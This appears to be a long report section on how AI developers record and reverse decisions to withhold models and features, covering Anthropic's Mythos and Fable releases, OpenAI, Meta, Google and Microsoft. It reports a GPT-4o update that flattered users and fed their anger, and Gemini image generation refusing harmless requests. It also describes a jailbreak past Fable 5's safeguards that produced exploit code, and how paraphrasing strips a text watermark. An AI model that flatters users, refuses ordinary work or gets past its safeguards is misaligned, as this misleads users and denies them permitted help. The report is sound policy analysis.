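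Anthropic thought that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible, so in the launch post it aimed to make jailbreaks so slow and costly that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. For the same reason, it began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days to help it spot new kinds of attack. The aim is reasonable, and probably the only realistic one, but it is weaker than reliably preventing misuse.

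When Anthropic reversed the decision, it publicly addressed the main reason it had given in April. It opened the June card's chapter on hacking by recalling why it had restricted Mythos Preview, then gave detailed evidence about the safeguards, including evidence that didn't help its case. The card also has a dated list of corrections, which shows, for example, that Anthropic changed one of the new safeguards two days after launch.

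The June card has no section on the release decision, although Anthropic had written in April that it "always" included one. Anthropic had used a dedicated section to explain why it was withholding the previous model. To understand why it decided to sell the next one, readers have to piece together its reasons from a launch post and several chapters of test results.

Anthropic also said little in June about whether defenders had used their head start. Project Glasswing was meant to let them fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. By 22 May the partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, but fixing them was slow. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. This backlog is an argument against releasing Fable 5 only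 if the model's safeguards fail, because attackers could then use it to find the unfixed flaws.

The second review rightly looked beyond the original objection. In April Anthropic had been fairly relaxed about the risk of novel biological weapons. In June it called the same judgement "much less clear" and sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. It had also reworded the threshold, as it had said in April it probably would, from whether a model could significantly help people develop such weapons to whether it could take the place of scarce experts. "Does not cross the threshold" therefore refers to a different threshold in each card.

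### The export-control order

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic received a letter signed by the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether in the United States or abroad. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

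Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular item. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called it unprecedented to extend export controls to AI models and access to them.

Most of what the public knows about the evidence comes from Anthropic. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On the evening of the order, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

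The company argued that the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. In its tests of other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all of them, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It added that new launches would more or less stop if the government applied this standard to everyone. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Comparing Fable 5 with weaker models is the right way to test whether the jailbreak added any danger, but the company running the test had the most to gain.

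The administration may have been objecting to Anthropic's conduct, which Anthropic's tests of other models do not address. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported a senior official's claim that Anthropic had damaged the government's trust by how it reacted to concerns about Fable 5. The official was anonymous, and a Commerce Department spokesperson declined to comment, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

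Bloomberg made the letter public on 16 June. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog described it as a secret letter, issued without warning, that had in effect withdrawn a technology worldwide. Two days later Lutnick received the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), which called the order an apparently significant new use of export powers that raised questions for the whole industry.

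Meanwhile, Anthropic trained another classifier to block the technique in the Amazon report. The classifier blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic was now blocking behaviour it regarded as routine defensive work. Researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong.

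On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quoted his letter, which credited "significant progress" and mentioned, without details, Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* argued that the letter did little to explain why the government had used export controls in the first place.

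Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach people who should not have them. His use of "now" suggests that something had changed, presumably the classifier. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

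The government's record is better than Anthropic's at showing who made the decision, because Lutnick signed the order, but it is worse in most other respects. The text of the order is public, but the explanations for it came from an anonymous official and from the company that received it. The government did not publicly state what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new classifier met a requirement or only helped the two sides reach a settlement.

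The dispute did push Anthropic towards a more usable standard. It began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scale rates a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic had had such a scale in April, it could have promised to release a Mythos-class model only if testers found no jailbreak above a stated severity, and others could have checked whether that condition was met.

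### OpenAI's restricted models

In 2026 OpenAI also restricted access to two specialised models, GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-Rosalind, and reportedly released GPT-5.6 first as a limited preview at the government's request. A specialised model may stay restricted indefinitely without anyone expecting a further decision, whereas Anthropic had said from the start that it wanted to release models like Mythos Preview widely. If the reports about GPT-5.6 are right, the government made its request before general release, which is much less disruptive than an order three days afterwards. Such a request also makes the decision harder to record, because the developer may not know all of the government's reasons.

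### Prudence or marketing

Calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity, as critics had said of GPT-2. Willison made the same point about Mythos Preview but thought Anthropic's caution was probably justified. The restriction kept the model in the news. In *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the June launch, the education company DeepLearning.AI recalled "months of headlines that teased" a model with extraordinary abilities.

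Willison had checked Anthropic's claim that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. He located the fix, dated 25 March, and confirmed that the surrounding code was that old. He also quoted maintainers of the Linux kernel and of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, who said that AI-assisted bug reports had recently gone from mostly worthless to often very good. Their accounts support Anthropic's warning about the trend. They also suggest that other models were already finding real flaws and that Mythos Preview was less exceptional than the publicity implied.

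Later results mostly support the claims about the model's abilities. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Reviewers, most of them from independent security firms, checked 1,752 open-source flaws that the model had rated as serious. About 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

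Withholding the model may have been both prudent and good for business. Anthropic gave up nine weeks of general sales and offered up to $100 million in free usage, but it also got a lot of attention for a product line that it then sold to everyone. Its motives matter less because it published evidence that others could check, and most of that evidence held up.

### What later releases kept of the decision

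In September, Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that it was releasing the model in two forms, "as with previous models in this class". The card again has no section on the release decision.

Anthropic also relaxed one of the safeguards in the September release. Any user of Fable 5.1 can ask it to look for vulnerabilities in source code, as users of another model, Opus 5, already could. In April, Anthropic had been worried about two abilities, finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them. Finding them was also most of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June. There is a decent argument for allowing it, since Anthropic had shown in June that weaker models could do some of the same work. But Anthropic mentioned neither the April decision nor the June order in the card's summary. A company can undo much of a decision not to release through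 adjustments like this one, without formally considering whether to reverse it.

The original reasons are still easy to find. In October, Anthropic announced three levels of access for security professionals and put the notice at the top of the April announcement, leaving the old text below. Readers see the current rules and then the condition from April, with no mention in between that Anthropic decided in June that it had met that condition.

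## What happened to features and products that were withheld or withdrawn?

AI developers also withhold or withdraw individual features, such as face recognition in smart glasses or a tool that copies voices. System cards and frontier safety policies mostly cover whole models, so the public account of a decision about a feature may be a single blog post or a newspaper story based on leaks. Companies have kept to some of these decisions for years and have reversed, or prepared to reverse, others.

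### Face recognition at Meta

In November 2021 Meta announced that it would shut down Facebook's face recognition system. The system compared faces in photos with stored templates, which are numerical descriptions of people's faces, and used the matches to suggest tags and to tell people when they appeared in someone else's picture. It matched only people who had opted in, who made up more than a third of Facebook's daily users. Pesenti (2021), then Meta's vice president of AI, wrote in *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition* that the company would delete more than a billion templates.

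Pesenti's reasons were that public concern about the technology was growing and regulators had not yet set clear rules for it. Pesenti also acknowledged that the site would become less accessible to blind users, because the photo descriptions Facebook generates for them would no longer name people. About 4% of the descriptions had included names.

This is a better public account of a refusal than most. Pesenti distinguished broad identification, which Meta was moving away from company-wide, from narrow uses it would keep working on, such as unlocking a device or a locked account. He left open the possibility of face recognition that runs entirely on a person's own device, and promised that Meta would "continue to be public about intended use" of any such technology. He did not say what would lead Meta to reconsider broad identification. The complaint about missing rules suggests that new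 rules might, but Meta never committed to waiting for them.

The public knows much less about a second refusal from the same year. Meta considered putting face recognition into its first Ray-Ban smart glasses but dropped the idea because of technical difficulties and ethical concerns, according to *Meta to add facial recognition technology to its smart glasses* (Oman Observer, 2026). The article reprints a *New York Times* report, which revealed that Meta was planning the feature again under the internal name Name Tag. Name Tag would let wearers identify people and get information about them from Meta's AI assistant.

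The reporters had seen an internal document from May 2025 in which staff acknowledged "safety and privacy risks" and planned to offer Name Tag first to people attending a conference for the blind and then to the public. Staff also thought the timing was good because the groups most likely to attack the launch would be busy with other things in a "dynamic political environment". That reasoning has no bearing on whether the concerns of 2021 were right. Meta had also relaxed its internal privacy reviews in January 2025, giving its privacy teams less influence over launches and limiting how long a review could take.

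Meta told the newspaper that it was "still thinking through options". But WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* (June 2026) reported that it had already started sending the software to customers. The glasses' companion app, downloaded more than 50 million times, had contained core parts of the system since January. Three AI models on the phone would find a face, crop it and turn it into a template. The app would compare the template with others stored on the phone, in a database set up to receive updates from Meta. It would also save the faces it failed to recognise. Two outside security researchers reproduced key parts of the analysis.

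Nobody could use the feature, and the analysis does not show that Meta had identified anyone with it. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the feature "does not exist", and its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, called the reporting "incredibly misleading". A day after the story appeared, Meta released a version of the app with nearly all the feature's code removed. It had declined to answer WIRED's ten questions, including whether it had already built the database of faces. Stone later described the feature as purely exploratory, according to Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026). Meta had promised in 2021 to be open about its intentions, but outsiders learned of this plan from leaked documents and from taking the app apart.

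In July 2026 Bosworth publicly argued for the feature. *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that he said the most common request from blind people was to know who was in the room with them, and that people with brain injuries wanted help remembering whom they were talking to. He said they were asking about people they knew and did not want a central database of faces. Meta was still considering the feature and had not launched it.

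This is a good argument, and the head of Be My Eyes, a company that makes tools for blind people, had told the *New York Times* much the same. But Pesenti had already weighed the benefit to blind users in 2021, and Meta had decided that it did not outweigh the concerns. To justify a different decision now, Meta would have to explain what has changed since then, either in public concern or in the rules.

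Storing templates on the phone fits the exception that Pesenti left open. But that exception was easier to apply to unlocking a phone, where the owner chooses to scan their own face, than to glasses, which point at other people. Meta had considered making anyone with a public Instagram account recognisable. That would be broader than the system it shut down, which matched only people who had opted in. Bosworth's version would be narrower, limited to people the wearer knows.

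Deleting the templates only partly protected the 2021 decision from being reversed. Meta cannot reuse the old templates, and rebuilding a database of that size would take work. But Meta still knows how to make templates and can make new ones from new pictures.

### Longer-lasting refusals over face analysis

Three other large companies limited their face-analysis services in these years. In December 2018 Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, wrote on the company's blog that Google Cloud would not sell a general-purpose face recognition service until it had worked through important questions of technology and policy. Walker did not list the questions or say who would decide that Google had answered them. The refusal was narrow. Google Photos already grouped pictures by face, and in 2019 Google began offering approved media companies a tool that recognises celebrities. Google otherwise kept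 to it for years, and as of 2025 Google Cloud's standard image-analysis service could detect a face but not identify the person.

Microsoft announced in June 2022 that it would retire tools that claimed to infer a person's emotions from their face, along with tools that guessed attributes such as age and gender. It said that scientists do not agree on what "emotions" are, that a link between expression and feeling may not hold across regions and groups of people, and that inferring emotions raised privacy concerns. New customers lost access at once, and existing customers had a year to stop using the tools. Microsoft kept some of the tools' abilities for Seeing AI, its app for blind people.

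Microsoft set no condition for bringing the tools back, but its first two reasons suggest that reopening the decision would require evidence that software can reliably read emotions from faces in different populations. A rival's launch or a change in the political mood would not be relevant. Meta's reasons, public concern and the lack of rules, are harder to test with evidence, and Meta can more easily decide for itself that they no longer apply.

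In June 2020, during the racial justice protests in the United States, Amazon banned police from using its face recognition service for one year, which it hoped would give Congress time to pass rules. Congress did not, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the ban indefinitely, according to The Record's *Facebook to drop Face Recognition*. The original end date was useful because it made Amazon decide again, in public, at a known time. Under the indefinite ban, Amazon no longer has to explain its decision unless it wants to change the policy.

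Readers can easily overestimate how firmly companies have kept such refusals, because the evidence is usually that no product has appeared. Until June 2026, the same evidence would have suggested that Meta was keeping its refusal too.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Its report on the episode, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is the fullest public account by an AI company of how it overrode a warning from its own testers.

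The fault came from training. After the initial training, OpenAI improves its models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to write the kind that scores well. The signals measure qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them, and OpenAI believed that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

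Before the launch, the results of OpenAI's standard tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. OpenAI had also given the new version to a small share of users in an A/B test, which compared their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no test in the launch process measured it.

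The warning came from expert testers, employees who talk to each new model to judge how it behaves. Some said this one "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI wrote that it then had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of positive signals from users, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

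OpenAI gave the numbers too much weight relative to the testers' judgment. The standard tests did not cover the problem, and the A/B test was arguably worse, because a model that flatters people should do well on a test of whether people like it. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then used users' approval to check the result, so the same bias could pass through both steps. The testers were the only people in the process judging the model's manner by another standard.

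By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the updated model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that more than 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Willison (2025) criticised that statement as "relatively thin" but welcomed the longer one that followed, comparing it to the reports engineers write after a service breaks down.

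Even the longer account leaves out much that a decision record would contain, including the names of the people who made the decision, the number of testers who had doubts, and any figures from the A/B test. Its description of the warning is also vaguer than what some staff remembered. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But in November 2025 the *New York Times* reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the update too eager to validate users, and that employees remembered a Slack channel for discussing the problem. The difference matters because a company can more easily excuse overriding a vague unease than a correct diagnosis.

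OpenAI promised to change how it reviewed launches. The most important promise was that it would treat problems of behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It would also:

- add tests for sycophancy to the launch process and improve its other tests
- give more weight to the judgement of expert testers
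- sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch
- announce even subtle updates, and explain their known limitations

Outsiders can check some of this. OpenAI added the tests and published sycophancy results in the GPT-5 system card in August 2025. That October, it said it would also test future models for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, as a standard part of its pre-release safety checks.

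The promise about announcements is harder to assess. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* are frequent and detailed, and the entries for 25 August 2026 even explain which subscribers can share a scheduled task. But those entries are about features, and changes in a model's manner are harder to see. Only OpenAI knows whether it has announced every such change.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it has kept its main promise, because users never see the testers' comments or the updates the company holds back. Checking would require internal records of what the testers said before each launch and what the company then did.

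### Pictures of people in Gemini

At the start of February 2024, Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot. Users soon found that it drew historical figures, including Nazi-era German soldiers, with the wrong ethnicity. On 22 February, after these public failures, Google withdrew Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people.

The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive then in charge of search, published an explanation on Google's blog. Google had tuned the generator to show a range of people, because earlier image generators often hadn't, but had not accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests. Raghavan wrote that Google would improve the feature significantly and test it extensively before turning it back on, but he did not say how it would measure success. A few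 days later Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said he hoped to have the feature back within a couple of weeks.

On 28 August 2024, six months after withdrawing the feature, Google announced that paying subscribers would again be able to generate images of people, at first in English, using a new model called Imagen 3. It credited technical improvements, better test sets and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Google would not allow photorealistic images of identifiable people, any depiction of children, or very gory, violent or sexual scenes.

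The wait was much more consistent with Raghavan's condition than with Hassabis's forecast, which suggests that the condition had some effect. Google did not publish test results showing how often the new model made the old mistakes, though users could try the same historical requests themselves. Most of the limits dealt with other risks, such as faked pictures of real people, so Google had reviewed more than the original complaint. It later loosened its limits on images of real people, and by August 2025 it was promoting a Gemini image editor that could use people's own photographs to put them and their friends into new scenes.

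### ChatGPT's adult mode

OpenAI, by contrast, publicly announced plans to allow erotica in ChatGPT, then reversed the decision. ChatGPT had restricted sexual content since its launch. In October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that verified adults would soon be able to generate erotica, and that OpenAI wanted to "treat adult users like adults" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*). He first promised it for December.

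In the announcement, Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive because of concerns about users' mental health, and that it had since mitigated the serious problems and had new tools. The post gave no results to support this. When people criticised the plan, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*. That answers people who think erotica is wrong, but it does not address the worry that some users might become attached to a chatbot in ways that harm them.

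In practice, the launch depended mainly on having a way to tell adults from children. OpenAI moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026, and in January it began using age-prediction software worldwide. In March it postponed the launch again. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* quoted a spokesperson who said the company wanted to focus on work that was "a higher priority for more users right now", including the model's intelligence and personality. The spokesperson added that OpenAI still believed in the principle but would need more time to get the experience right.

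Later that month OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, attributed this to opposition from employees, advisers and investors. OpenAI confirmed the hold and said it was refocusing on other products, which was also its reason for closing its video app Sora that week, according to TechSpot. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported that the company also gave a reason that had more to do with safety, which was that it wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding on the product.

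That research is the closest thing to a condition for reopening the decision. It is a weak condition because OpenAI gave no date and did not say what result would count for or against a launch. It does at least address the right question, unlike the talk of priorities.

Meanwhile, OpenAI has also used the age checks for another purpose. In August 2026 it began moving every user it detects as under 18 into a separate version of ChatGPT that avoids romantic language and does not imply that it has feelings (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). OpenAI has therefore built at least part of what it had said it needed for adult mode, but adult mode still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in a Brazilian newspaper.

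A future manager at OpenAI could learn a fair amount from this public history, but not why the company said no. In October, OpenAI announced under Altman's name why it was going ahead. It gave its reasons for stopping in scattered short statements by spokespeople, and the objections from inside the company are known only through the press.

### Voice Engine and the text watermark

OpenAI has also withheld two working tools, one that could help people deceive others and one that could help them detect deception.

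Voice Engine can imitate a person's speech from a 15-second recording. OpenAI developed it in late 2022 and used it for the preset voices in its own products, but did not let the public use it to copy voices of their choice. In March 2024, OpenAI announced that about ten developers were testing voice copying, including companies working on education and on communication aids for people who cannot speak. It said it would not release the tool widely for the time being because of the risk of impersonation, which it considered especially serious in an election year.

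OpenAI's announcement of its voice-cloning tool came closer than most to stating conditions that could be used to decide on a release. OpenAI thought that any wide release should include a check that the original speaker had knowingly agreed, and a list of forbidden voices to stop people imitating prominent figures. It also wanted changes outside its control, such as banks no longer accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. A year later, TechCrunch reported that the tool was still in limited preview. By the end of 2025, OpenAI was offering custom voices to selected business customers, who had to supply a recording of the speaker giving consent. The recording meets the first condition, and access was still limited, so the offering looks more like a staged release than a reversal.

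The text watermark is an unusual case, because here OpenAI withheld a safeguard. It would let OpenAI recognise text that ChatGPT had written, which teachers in particular wanted. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked on the problem at OpenAI, explained the basic method in a lecture in November 2022. A language model writes by giving each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability and then picking one at random. The watermark replaces the random choice with one that depends on a secret key:

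1. For each candidate token *i*, with probability *pᵢ*, the software uses the key and the preceding few tokens to compute a number *rᵢ* between 0 and 1.
2. It picks the token with the largest value of *rᵢ*^(1/*pᵢ*). Anyone without the key sees what looks like an ordinary random choice, because each token still comes up with probability *pᵢ*.
3. To test a text, someone with the key recomputes *r* for every token in it and adds up ln(1/(1 − *r*)). Ordinary text averages about 1 per token, and watermarked text averages more.

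In a short text the two averages can overlap by chance, but the difference becomes clearer as the text gets longer. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2024 that OpenAI's tool was 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough text. It also reported that the tool had been ready for about a year and that OpenAI had debated it internally for two years. 99.9% is also the low end of the accuracy range OpenAI thought a practical detector would need when it was releasing GPT-2 in stages.

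OpenAI responded by adding an explanation to an earlier blog post. It wrote that the watermark survived light paraphrasing, but that people could remove it by translating the text or having another model reword it. It also worried that the tool might stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a language other than their own. Both objections are serious, because teachers would catch only careless students, and a correct detection does not show that a student did anything wrong.

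The *Journal* found another reason in a 2023 OpenAI survey, in which nearly a third of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if OpenAI watermarked its text and a rival did not. OpenAI did not mention this concern in its blog post. If the concern influenced the decision, its public explanation omitted the reason most likely to change. That reason partly changed in 2024, when Google began watermarking text from Gemini and published its method for others to use, so at least one large rival no longer offered unmarked text. OpenAI had not released its text watermark as of late 2025.

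### The cases compared

The last column applies only where a company has released or prepared to release something it had withheld, or has reversed a decision to release something.

| Case | Reason given | Condition for return | Outcome | Earlier reasons answered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: face recognition, 2021 | Public concern and a lack of clear rules | None stated | Considering it for smart glasses as of July 2026 | Partly: templates on the phone, but no answer on rules |
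| Google: general face recognition service, 2018 | Open questions of technology and policy | Working through those questions, which Google did not list | No general service as of 2025 | – |
| Microsoft: emotion recognition, 2022 | Weak science, doubts about different populations, privacy | None stated | Existing customers lost access in 2023 | – |
| Amazon: face recognition for police, 2020 | Time for Congress to pass rules | One-year limit at first, then none | Extended indefinitely in 2021 | – |
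| OpenAI: GPT-4o update, 2025 | Sycophancy | None for this version; new tests for later ones | Withdrawn within days | Testers' warning answered only after the withdrawal |
| Google: pictures of people in Gemini, 2024 | Inaccurate images and needless refusals | Improvement and extensive testing | Returned after six months, with limits | Partly: changes described, no results published |
| OpenAI: adult mode, 2026 | Other priorities and unknown effects on users | Research on effects, with no date or standard | No launch date as of September 2026 | October's case for release not answered in detail |
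| OpenAI: Voice Engine, 2024 | Impersonation | Speaker's consent and a list of forbidden voices | Custom voices for selected customers by late 2025 | Partly: consent required |
| OpenAI: text watermark, 2024 | Easy to remove, possible stigma; reportedly also loss of users | None stated | Not released as of late 2025 | – |

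## Why are negative decisions reversed, and which reversals are justified?

A company can reverse a decision not to release without learning anything new about the danger, because staff keep asking, rivals launch something similar, or the people who remember the original reasons leave. From outside, such a reversal looks much the same as one made for a good reason.

### Repeated asking

Suppose a committee reviews a withheld feature every month, and each review has a 10% chance of approving release even without new evidence. The chance of release within a year is then 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72%. If the committee met once a quarter, the chance would be about 34%.

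The calculation treats the reviews as independent, but in practice successive reviews share members and documents, so their decisions tend to repeat. In the extreme case, one committee in ten would approve the feature at the first meeting and the other nine never would, so the chance of release stays at 10% however often they meet. In a milder case, half of all committees approve it 2% of the time and half approve it 18% of the time. The average is still 10%, but the chance of release within a year is about 56%.

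Dependence between decisions can also make release more likely. If each refusal adds one percentage point to the next month's chance of release, perhaps because reviewers get tired of the argument, the chance of release within the year rises from 72% to about 87%.

A committee that stays consistent by repeating its last decision will also repeat any mistakes in it. It would do better to reopen the question when something relevant has changed, whether or not the team has asked again.

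### OpenAI's competitor clause

Some developers' safety policies contain a competitor clause, which lets the developer change its safety requirements according to what rival developers do. One example is OpenAI's frontier safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself, and it sets two thresholds for dangerous ability, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm.

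If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first rigorously confirm that the other developer has done this. It may then make the change only if it:

- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim

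The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model prevent less harm once people can get the same help from another. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported objections. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the company was signalling that "none of what they say about AI safety is carved in stone". Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, saw a race to the bottom.

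Two developers that both followed OpenAI's clause on lowering safeguards could not start a race to the bottom against each other, because neither may lower its safeguards until the other has released something with weaker ones. But one careless rival is enough to trigger the clause, and OpenAI then has to keep its safeguards only somewhat stronger than that rival's. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent a large drop, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

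When OpenAI's advisory group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient under the framework, it also considers the "baseline risk" from comparable models that other companies have deployed. OpenAI does not apply the three conditions to this step. A rival's launch could therefore make the group more willing to approve a model without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered any requirement.

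### Anthropic gives up pausing alone

Anthropic went further in a rewritten policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Under earlier versions, it had committed to bringing the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, and not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Those commitments implied pausing alone if necessary. In the new version, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

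The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies this as a response to a collective action problem, in which each party's sensible choice depends on what the others do. The danger to society depends on the actions of all developers combined. If one pauses to add safeguards while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concluded that such a pause could make the world less safe. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

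Anthropic kept some commitments to delay, which depend on what its competitors are doing. Most concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
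| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better precaution, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | Nothing specific, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

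Anthropic's argument is about the situation in the bottom row, which is also where a promise would be hardest to keep.

The two companies also treat uncertainty about rivals differently. OpenAI's requirement applies until the company has confirmed that a rival has been careless, so it still binds OpenAI when nobody knows what other companies are doing, which is normal. Anthropic's commitments to delay mostly don't apply in that situation, because they depend on good evidence about its rivals, which Anthropic admits it will often lack. However, if a comparison with rivals plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, must approve the risk assessment. Normally, two executives can approve it.

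The race began even though Anthropic held back the first Claude, which lends real support to the collective action argument. But the argument assumes that a pause by one careful developer would not persuade other companies or governments to slow down, and that this developer does enough good at the frontier to make up for adding one more dangerous model. Both assumptions are hard to test, and a company that sells frontier models has a strong financial interest in believing them. Any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make the same argument.

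### The dispute over the change

Some critics said Anthropic employees had told them repeatedly that the policy bound the company to pause if its models became dangerous enough, and that people had made career decisions on that understanding. Defenders answered that everyone should have expected a new kind of policy to change a great deal. They also pointed out that early proposals for such policies had allowed an escape clause in case a careless rival came close. Anthropic's own summary supports the critics' account of the old commitment, which the company describes as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

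The dispute became much more public on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The centre's grounds included the dropped commitments to pause, according to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026). It also accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills, and of warning about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage. The signatories included safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible. There were more than 1,000 of them by 24 November, according to *AISN #86*, the centre's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

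It is fair to say that Anthropic weakened its commitment, because it no longer promises to do something difficult that it used to promise. But it did not make the February change quietly, since it described the old commitment in the new policy and gave its reason for dropping it. Google did much less to explain its earlier refusals when it launched Bard.

Twelve days after the statement, Amodei published an essay that bears on the charge but does not directly reply to it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*,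 reported that Anthropic had also paused general release of new advanced models. The company would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable ones.

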